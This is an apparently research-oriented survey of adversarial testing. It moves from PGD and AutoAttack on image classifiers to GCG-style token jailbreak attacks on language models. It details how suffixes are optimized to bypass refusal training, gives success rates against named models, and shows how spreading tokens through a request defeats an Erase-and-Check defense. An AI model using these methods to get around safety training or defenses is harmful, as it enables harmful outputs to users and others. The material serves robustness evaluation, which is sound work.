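# Gradient-based token attacks and embedding attacks as a standard white-box test for language models

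## What PGD does for image classifiers and what a language-model counterpart would need

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Researchers use these attacks as tests because a thorough search that finds no such input is evidence about the model's worst case, about which ordinary test data reveal little. For image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "cat" or "truck", the standard attack since about 2017 has been projected gradient descent (PGD). Researchers have proposed several candidates for an equivalent test of language models. Token attacks, of which Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best known, produce a string of ordinary text. Embedding attacks directly optimize the numbers that the model receives at its input. Comparing either kind with PGD requires knowing what PGD does and how much of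 its success depends on the nature of images.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers, and does all further computation on those vectors. Developers give chat models refusal training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) defines a jailbreak attack as one that tries to bypass these safety mechanisms and induce harmful output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injection, where an outsider works against the intent of the user, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that the model will read.

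An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the model's outputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which a judge, human or automatic, counts the attack as a success. Work on images usually reports the opposite measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack.

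### The PGD update

Every classifier comes with a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it, within a limit, since an attacker who may repaint the whole picture proves nothing. The usual limit is that no pixel value may move by more than a small amount ε. The pictures that respect this limit form the allowed set (mathematicians call it an ℓ∞ ball around the original). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, searched this set by repeating one update:

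x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps. The gradient ∇L contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set, which here means clipping any pixel value outside its allowed range. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, it increases the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

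The group's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, use pixel values from 0 to 255, with ε set to 8 and α to 2. A value that starts at 120 can therefore end anywhere between 112 and 128. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because the projection brings 130 back to 128. All the other values in the picture move at the same time. In practice, the search begins at a random point in the allowed set, and a careful tester repeats it from several.

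PGD owes much of its success to how well images suit it. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so a small step along the gradient still gives a valid image, and the loss changes roughly as the gradient predicts. The set of allowed changes is also small and precisely defined, so two laboratories that test a model at ε = 8 are testing it against the same perturbations. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such sets match real threats poorly, but defend them as useful because the problem is well defined and because a model that fails inside so small a set will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

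The starting point of the search also matters little. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this the group conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, and the group acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

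Finally, a run takes little computation. The group used between 7 and 100 steps, each requiring one forward and one backward pass through the network. On their robust classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Twenty runs of 100 steps, which take fifty times the computation, reduced it to 89.3%.

PGD takes little compute, which also made it useful for defense. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Nine years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes this method as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

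### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester some choices, and bad ones can make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this accidentally by multiplying all the model's internal scores by a large constant, which changes none of the model's decisions and makes it no safer.

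Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, so that rescaling the scores cannot flatten the loss, and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses 5,000 queries and no gradients. The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations at a time, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

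Croce and Hein ran this bundle on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. The variety of attacks in the bundle mattered a good deal. On one defended model, PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, while PGD with the other loss left zero. Adversarially trained models held up far better. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. For one digit classifier, a proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points.

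Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, and explicitly not as the ultimate attack. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they selected from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although nearly all the original papers already included adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defense. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A default attack quickly identifies weak defenses and gives researchers a common measure for comparison, but they still need to look for weaknesses specific to each defense.

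### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable, and anyone can check the bad input it found. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that a failed attack has two possible explanations. The model may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to find a bad input that exists. How likely each explanation is depends on the attack's power, meaning how often it succeeds when success is possible.

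Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 proposed defenses are breakable, and that a tester's attack breaks 98% of those. It breaks 882 and misses 18. It also fails, rightly, on the 100 defenses that are sound. Of its 118 failures, then, 18 concern breakable defenses, and a defense that has survived the attack still has a 15% chance of being breakable. Now give the tester an attack that breaks only half of the breakable defenses. It misses 450, and its failures number 550. A survivor is breakable with a chance of 82%, hardly better than the 90% that one would have guessed without running any attack. In general, if p is the share of breakable defenses and w the attack's power, the chance after a failure is

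p(1 − w) / ( p(1 − w) + 1 − p ).

The assumed 90% is plausible. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, though they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is imperfect. Calling a defense "breakable" is a clearer oversimplification, because real defenses often fail on some inputs and hold on others.

For small networks, an attack's power can be measured exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a solver that, given enough time, either finds an attack on a picture or proves that none exists. One digit classifier, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.1, mislabeled 1.89% of the unaltered test pictures. PGD raised the error to 4.11%, and the solver showed that the true worst case was 4.38%. PGD therefore found attacks on about 89% of the correctly labeled pictures that were open to attack.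 For a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the three errors were 26.13%, 39.22% and 48.98%, and PGD's share fell to about 57%.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of PGD missing an adversarial image. With 200 steps and ten restarts, PGD failed to make a classifier misread an image of an "eight". A solver then found a version that the classifier read as a "two", in a corner of the allowed set that the gradients did not lead to. An attack's power therefore varies with the model, and in these experiments it shrank as the allowed set grew.

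### Gradient masking and the sanity checks

Some defenses weaken gradient-based attacks without making the model safer, which is called gradient masking. The model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial inputs, but those inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defenses accepted at one conference relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of the defenses included steps with no derivative or an incorrect one. Others added randomness, which made any single gradient unreliable, or chained together so many computations that gradients vanished or exploded.

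Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a practical attack measures only a proxy for the true worst case, and that a developer who optimizes against this proxy may, without meaning to mislead anyone, produce a model that resists that attack but remains vulnerable to others.

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues drew up checks that can expose the problem, and most of them rest on simple logic:

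- More steps should not hurt. If a one-step attack beats a many-step one, the longer search is getting stuck. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the search had not finished.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because an attacker who has the gradients is free to ignore them. Random guessing, by the same reasoning, should not turn up bad inputs that the gradient search missed.
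- A larger ε should raise the success rate, and an attack without any limit should reach 100%. Once every pixel may move by half its range, the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform gray, from which no classifier can recover the label.

The k-Winners-Take-All defense clearly fails the second check. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump and the gradients become uninformative. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it, the three gradient-based attacks left accuracies of 40%, 32% and 79%, the last equal to its accuracy without an attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20%.

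These checks detect symptoms, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defense may well pass all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test, in which they plant a weakness and check whether the attack finds it. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer. For each test image, they train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies at the very edge of the allowed set. A successful attack on the new model must then exist, so an attack method that fails to find one is too weak.

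Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. In the worst case described, the original attack found a planted weakness for only 4% of the pictures because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. With the bug fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defense's accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The other two evaluations were also flawed but passed, so the test does not catch every mistake. In one of them, a sound attack had been given the wrong labels, a kind of mistake that a planted weakness does not reveal.

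### Criteria for a language-model counterpart

According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers treated language models like image classifiers and hoped that automated gradient attacks would work on them too. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that jailbreaks have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet, and lists six properties it should have. Two of them, black-box access and transfer to other models, matter mostly for attacking closed commercial systems, so a developer testing its own weights can do without them. For a white-box test, the history of PGD suggests five criteria.

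The first requirement is power, because a weak attack's failure is no evidence that a model is robust. Exact solvers are infeasible for large language models, so an attack's power has to be measured against planted weaknesses or, more often, other attacks. Many past evaluations did badly by this measure. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Even for images, attack implementations vary enough in quality that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

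A standard attack must also work reliably without tuning. If an attack is strong only when its inventors run it, its failure in an ordinary evaluation is weak evidence that the model is robust. AutoAttack met this requirement by using the same fixed settings for every model. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

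The amount of compute a test needs determines whether anyone runs it properly or repeats it. The original GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a 20-token suffix, while a typical PGD run takes a hundred steps or fewer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues from such figures that language-model defenses are unlikely to get the kind of independent re-testing that broke more than 50 published image defenses, because few outsiders will have the resources or the incentive.

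A test also needs a well-defined allowed set, and text has no natural ε. An attacker might add 20 tokens or 200, readable or garbled, before the request or after it, and each choice defines a different test. The sets are enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different suffixes of length 20. They are also discrete, so a small step along a gradient usually produces a vector that matches no token. An embedding attack accepts such vectors, which changes the allowed set again. Even the check on unlimited attacks loses its justification, because a longer suffix does not by itself turn a refusal into a harmful answer the way a large enough ε turns a photograph gray. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacks against language models is not making any progress, partly because its problems are less clearly defined than the earlier ones about images.

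The last criterion is a success measure that tracks real harm. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model's free text has to be interpreted, because an answer that starts by complying may contain nothing useful to a criminal. In the human evaluation reported in *All you need to break LLMs*, automatic judges overstated the attack success rate by up to 213%.

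## How GCG searches over tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a short suffix of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a request it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced the attack, and most later token attacks extend it.

The suffix has L positions, each holding one token from the model's vocabulary V. The attacker also picks a target string, usually the opening of a compliant answer, and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply that way. If the target consists of the tokens y1 to yH, the quantity to minimize is the target-string loss:

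loss = −log p(y1, …, yH | request, suffix)

A language model gives a probability for each next token, and the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives the three tokens of a short target probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the target has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to start its response with the target.

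There are |V|^L possible suffixes, or about 10^90 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the usual L of 20, so GCG improves one suffix step by step, changing a single token each time. A 20-token suffix allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all would take that many runs of the model at each step. GCG uses the gradient to choose a few hundred to try.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

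The gradient estimate goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character. *HotFlip* represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. The model's computation is differentiable with respect to these entries, even though they are only ever 0 or 1 in real text, so one forward and one backward pass estimate the effect of every possible character swap. With a search that pursued several promising edits in parallel, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence.

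Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained classifiers to resist the attack. Training on real character swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on small perturbations of the character embeddings reduced it only to 87%. This was an early sign that a model trained to resist changes to its embeddings may still be vulnerable to changes in the text.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same estimate to study what language models had learned, rather than to attack them. They searched for a few "trigger" tokens that would make a model perform a task without any change to its weights. With the right triggers, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy. Their search takes one trigger position at a time, uses the gradient to shortlist the k most promising tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that performs best.

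GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it draws candidates from the shortlists of all positions at once, while AutoPrompt picks one position before each step. This change had a large effect, though Zou and colleagues call it seemingly minor. With 512 candidates per step for both methods, AutoPrompt made the chat model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% for AutoPrompt and 57% for GCG. This is probably because AutoPrompt wastes a step whenever the chosen position offers no good swap, while GCG can change a token at another position.

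### One step of the search

Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position of the suffix, and e(v) the embedding of a possible replacement v. The gradient ∇L of the loss at e gives a predicted change for the swap:

predicted change = ∇L · (e(v) − e)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The part of the formula containing e is the same for every v, so ranking the replacements by ∇L · e(v) alone gives the same order. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TAO-Attack* that this product is exactly the gradient with respect to the one-hot entry for v. One backward pass gives ∇L for all 20 positions, and multiplying it by the embedding table gives a prediction for each of the 640,000 swaps.

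With the default settings, a GCG step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the predicted change for every token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative predictions. The 20 shortlists together contain 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, each of which changes one token of the current suffix.
4. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes and compute the exact loss of each.
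5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest loss and repeat.

Over the usual 500 steps, this adds up to the 256,000 forward evaluations mentioned earlier, plus 500 backward passes. The search makes at most 500 token changes in total, an average of 25 per position. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster-GCG* that about 6% of the suffixes GCG evaluated were ones it had already tried. The published algorithm also never compares the best candidate in a batch with the suffix it replaces, so a step can increase the loss.

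### Why the gradient only shortlists

A toy case shows why GCG computes the exact loss of its candidates. Suppose an embedding is a single number x and the loss is (x − 2)². The current token is at x = 0, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. The two possible replacements in the vocabulary are at x = 1 and x = 5. The table also includes a move to x = 0.1, where no token exists, to illustrate the small step that PGD would take.

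| Move to | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 (no token here) | −0.4 | −0.39 |
| x = 1 | −4 | −3 |
| x = 5 | −20 | +5 |

The gradient strongly favors the token at 5, which is past the minimum at 2 and has a loss of 9. An attack that relied on the gradient alone would make this swap. If both tokens are in the batch, GCG computes their exact losses and picks the token at 1. But if the shortlist had room for only one token, it would contain the token at 5, and GCG would accept it.

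For this loss, the prediction is off by the square of the distance moved, which gives errors of 0.01, 1 and 25. PGD keeps the error small by taking small steps, but a token search has to jump to another token's embedding, however far away it is. In a real model, whose embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, direction matters too. Xu and colleagues point out that GCG's score combines the direction of a jump with its length, so a long jump in roughly the right direction can outrank a short one in exactly the right direction.

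The same problem appears in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025), which describes a search for pairs of tokens with a chosen degree of similarity inside a model. In the model's earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss, which the paper compares to taking steps that are too large. The search therefore excluded tokens with extreme predictions and rejected any swap that did not improve the loss enough.

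Li and colleagues tested GCG's predictions by comparing the predicted and true rankings of 640 shortlisted swaps. The rankings barely agreed, with a coefficient of 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. However, the comparison covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist. The gradient could be good at separating the top 256 tokens from the other 31,744 and still be poor at ordering those 256.

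Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, offer evidence that the gradient does carry some information about which tokens help. They used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the small model Gemma 2 2B, rather than text that produces a target string. Among shortlisted tokens, those ranked high improved the result hardly more often than those ranked low, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens the gradient ranked high. The gradient also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

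GCG can tolerate such a noisy gradient because it uses the exact loss to choose the final substitution. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this when it replaces the true gradient with an estimate from a forward pass, which takes less compute, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The noise is also why GCG needs a large batch. It runs 512 extra forward passes to change one token, while PGD changes every pixel without any.

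GCG also depends more on chance than PGD, where the starting point mattered little. Cardoso and colleagues started GCG several times from the same text, so that only the random draws differed. The median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the strongest activation found in a reference collection of ordinary text. Starting from fluent text beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. These runs tried only 32 candidates per step, which probably made luck more important than it is with 512. Still, one failed GCG run is weaker evidence about a model than one failed PGD run.

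### One request or many

The algorithm described so far finds a suffix for a single request. Zou and colleagues also gave a universal version, which searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds up the gradients to make the shortlists and adds up the losses to choose the best swap. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all those already included. Adding up the losses of several models in the same way gives a suffix that works on all of them. This is simplest when the models share a vocabulary.

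Each candidate now needs one evaluation per active request. If all 25 requests were active throughout, a run would take 6.4 million evaluations, the same as 25 single-request runs, but requests are added gradually, so the actual number is smaller. Once the attacker has a suffix, they can try it on any new request without repeating the search.

A single-request attack tests whether a working suffix exists for each request. A universal attack has to find one suffix that works on nearly all of them, which is much harder. A failed universal attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because each request might still have its own working suffix.

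### The results of 2023

The group tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark it built with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. For the strings, the optimized tokens formed the whole prompt, and only an exact reproduction of the string counted as a success. For the requests, any reasonable attempt to comply counted. The group compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, which search over continuous values and convert the result into tokens. Each method optimized 20 tokens over 500 steps. The table gives success rates in percent for two open models from 2023.

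| Model | Method | Exact string | Single request | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

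The suffixes also worked on some commercial models whose weights the group did not have. The group tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests and succeeded on 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one, while a universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests. A perfect search for a single request could hardly do worse than the universal suffix, because that suffix is among those it could choose. If the requests were about equally hard, the separate searches missed at least a third of the requests for which a working suffix existed. This fraction is rough because the two success rates come from different samples of the same benchmark. The fault may also lie partly with the loss, since a suffix can make the target string likely without making the model comply. Either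 way, GCG's failure on 44% of single requests did not show that the model was robust on them.

Later groups got similar figures for the single-request attack on this model, with Xu and colleagues measuring 54%. Results for the universal attack were far less consistent. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a 19.5% success rate on test requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with a trained classifier as the judge. Both the requests and the standard of success differ from those used in 2023. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, so even a useless answer could pass.

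GCG did worse on some newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), using GPT-4o as the judge, reports average success rates on AdvBench of 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal suffix optimized on 25 requests reached an average harmfulness score of about 0.28 out of 1 on Llama-3.1-8B. The scores were 0.049 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.026 on Qwen2.5-32B. Those two models gave compliant answers, but on unrelated topics such as fitness tips. Their scores were this low even on the 25 requests used in the search, so a failure to generalize can't be the only cause.

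### Where the optimized tokens go

GCG normally puts its tokens at the end of the request, but the attacker can choose any positions. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared two placements in *Beyond Suffixes*. Using 100 AdvBench requests and five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, they ran GCG once with the tokens before the request and once with the tokens after it. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They then moved each finished string to the other end of the request, without optimizing it again, and counted how often it worked in at least one of the two places.

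| Model | Optimized and tested in front | Optimized and tested behind | Optimized in front, tested in both places | Optimized behind, tested in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 | 61 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 94 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 40 | 36 | 41 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 91 | 99 | 97 |

Neither placement works better on all models. With 100 requests, chance can easily account for a few points, so the results for DeepSeek and Llama-2 show no clear difference. The gaps for Qwen and Mistral are large and run in opposite directions. A tester who used only the standard placement would conclude that Mistral is about twice as vulnerable as Qwen, at 94% against 45%. With the tokens in front, the difference shrinks to 71% against 60%. In the last two columns, the attacker gets two tries instead of one, so some of the increase there,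 such as the rise from 83% to 99% on Vicuna, may come from the extra try rather than the new position.

Optimized tokens can also go between the tokens of a request, not only at the front or the end. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried every gap in 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, optimizing five tokens for 100 steps in each gap. The end never gave the lowest loss, but if a request had 15 equally good gaps, the end would give the lowest loss only about three times in 50. The scan shows that the end has no special advantage, at least in such short runs.

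Scanning every gap is too slow for routine use, so the group devised a shortcut. It inserts a probe token into every gap, runs the model once, and measures how much attention each probe receives in the later layers just before the answer begins. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The method then distributes the attack's tokens over the gaps that receive the most attention and runs GCG as usual.

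Averaged over six models, this raised GCG's success rate from 66.7% to 80.0%. Most of the gain came from the three Llama models. The rate for Llama-2-7B rose from 52% to 80%, while Mistral-7B stayed at 86% and Qwen2.5 at 68%. It is less certain whether attention explains the gain. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks with the tokens in front, attention to those tokens was low in the later layers.

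The choice of position can matter even more when the model has a defense. Jeong and colleagues tested several defenses, including a version of Erase-and-Check that deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and checks whether what remains is harmful. Standard GCG, which puts all its tokens at the end, had a success rate of 0% against this defense, compared with 52% when the tokens were spread through the request.

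## Faster successors and what they gain at equal compute

*Claudini* (2026), which compares token attacks under equal conditions, counts more than thirty descendants of GCG. Most keep GCG's basic step and change one part of it. Their papers usually report more successes or faster runs than GCG, but "faster" can mean fewer steps, fewer seconds or fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications the hardware performs.

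These measures can differ by a factor of a hundred. Under a common approximation, a forward pass takes 2 operations per model parameter and token, and a backward pass takes 4. One GCG step with 512 candidates then uses as much compute as 515 forward passes, and the gradient accounts for 3 of them. An attack that follows the gradient without testing candidates can take about 170 steps with the same compute.

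### Better gradients

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and forgets the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, keep a running average instead. Their attack, MAC, ranks the possible swaps by

m(t) = μ · m(t−1) + (1 − μ) · g(t),

where g(t) is the gradient at step t. With μ at its default of 0.4, the previous gradient counts 40% as much as the current one, and the one before that 16%. Consecutive suffixes differ in only one token, so a swap that looks promising several times in a row is less likely to be a fluke. The gain was small when Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested both attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat for *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. MAC succeeded on 56% of 50 requests and GCG on 54%, a difference of one request.

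Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, change how the gradient travels through the model. (This is a different group from the one behind Faster-GCG.) A language model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction R(z) to its input z. The gradient therefore flows back through a block along two paths, the skip connection that passes z on unchanged and the module that computes R. In most blocks, the group found, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions and so weakened each other. Their method, LSGM, multiplies the module's contribution by a factor γ = 0.5, which makes the derivative of a block

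1 + γ · ∂R/∂z.

Any part of the gradient that has come through three modules thus counts only an eighth as much as before.

On 100 AdvBench requests, this raised the share of outputs that exactly matched the target string from 54% to 72%, and the success rate under HarmBench's classifier from 38% to 62%. Weakening the skip connections instead reduced both to zero. A deliberately wrong gradient can work better because the true one poorly predicts the effect of swapping whole tokens. To check which path carries the effect of a real swap, the group replaced a token at random and copied the resulting values of one path into a run on the original prompt. Copying the skip connection's values changed the loss much more than copying the module's. Adding LILA, a second technique that uses the activations of an intermediate layer, raised the exact-match rate to 87% and the success rate to 68%.

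### Several swaps per step

GCG computes 512 losses at each step and then makes a single swap. The I-GCG attack of Jia and colleagues takes the seven best swaps and builds seven candidates: one with the best swap, one with the best two, and so on up to all seven. If two swaps affect the same position, the later one replaces the earlier. I-GCG then computes the exact loss of each candidate and keeps the best, because swaps that each lower the loss may raise it when combined. The seven extra evaluations add little more than 1% to the compute per step.

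On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this change alone raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and lowered the average number of steps from 510 to 418. The paper's better-known result, a 100% success rate on four models, also relies on a different target string and on starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Starting from such a suffix alone reduced the average to 64 steps, but the tester must first use compute to find it.

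*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) objects to the extra evaluations and proposes an attack called MAGIC. MAGIC uses the gradient to select j positions worth changing, then changes about √j of them at once, so 16 positions lead to 4 swaps. It does not compare making the swaps separately with making them together.

### Cheaper steps

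Evaluating candidates takes nearly all of GCG's compute. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give most of this work to a much smaller draft model. The draft model evaluates all B candidates, while the attacked model evaluates only a few. The method scores how closely the two models' rankings of those few agree, and calls this score α. It then passes the draft model's best (1 − α) · B/R candidates to the attacked model for exact evaluation, where R is a fixed reduction factor. With B = 512 and R = 8, an agreement of 0.5 leaves 32 candidates and an agreement of 0.9 leaves about 6. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling made single-request attacks run 3.5 times as fast, with a success rate of 81%. However, the tester has to find a suitable draft model for each target.

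*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids the backward pass. Before the attack, it fits a linear regression to predict the gradient from the model's activations partway through a forward pass. GCG succeeded on 4.4% of HarmBench requests with predicted gradients and 5.0% with true gradients for Qwen3-4B, 50.9% and 49.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% for Llama-2-7B. These differences are within the margin of error. Using predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second.

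That gain would mostly disappear in a standard run, where the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the operations. The runs in these experiments took about 5 to 10 seconds per request, far too little for 256,000 evaluations, so the gradient must have taken a much larger share of the time. The predictor also needs retraining whenever the model, the objective or the type of request changes.

### Less greedy choices

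GCG always keeps the best candidate of its batch, which can lead the search into a dead end. T-GCG, the variant proposed in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, draws the next suffix at random instead, with

probability ∝ exp(−Δ/T).

Here Δ is the difference between a candidate's loss and the lowest loss in the batch, and T is a temperature that controls how random the search is. Suppose three candidates have losses of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.10. At T = 0.005, T-GCG picks the best one 88% of the time, the next one 12% of the time and the last almost never. At T = 0.01, it picks the best one 73% of the time and the next one 27% of the time. T-GCG fills its shortlists the same way, using the gradient instead of the loss.

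When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, T-GCG succeeded 73.6% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B and GCG 68.7%. Results varied by about five points between repeated runs, so the gain may be noise. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two methods did not clearly differ, and doubling the temperature made both figures worse.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, add variety by running many short searches and continuing only from the promising suffixes. Their method, BOSS, also gives more weight to the requests that are hardest to break, because a search that minimizes the average loss can concentrate on the easy ones. The group reports higher success rates in less time for several GCG variants.

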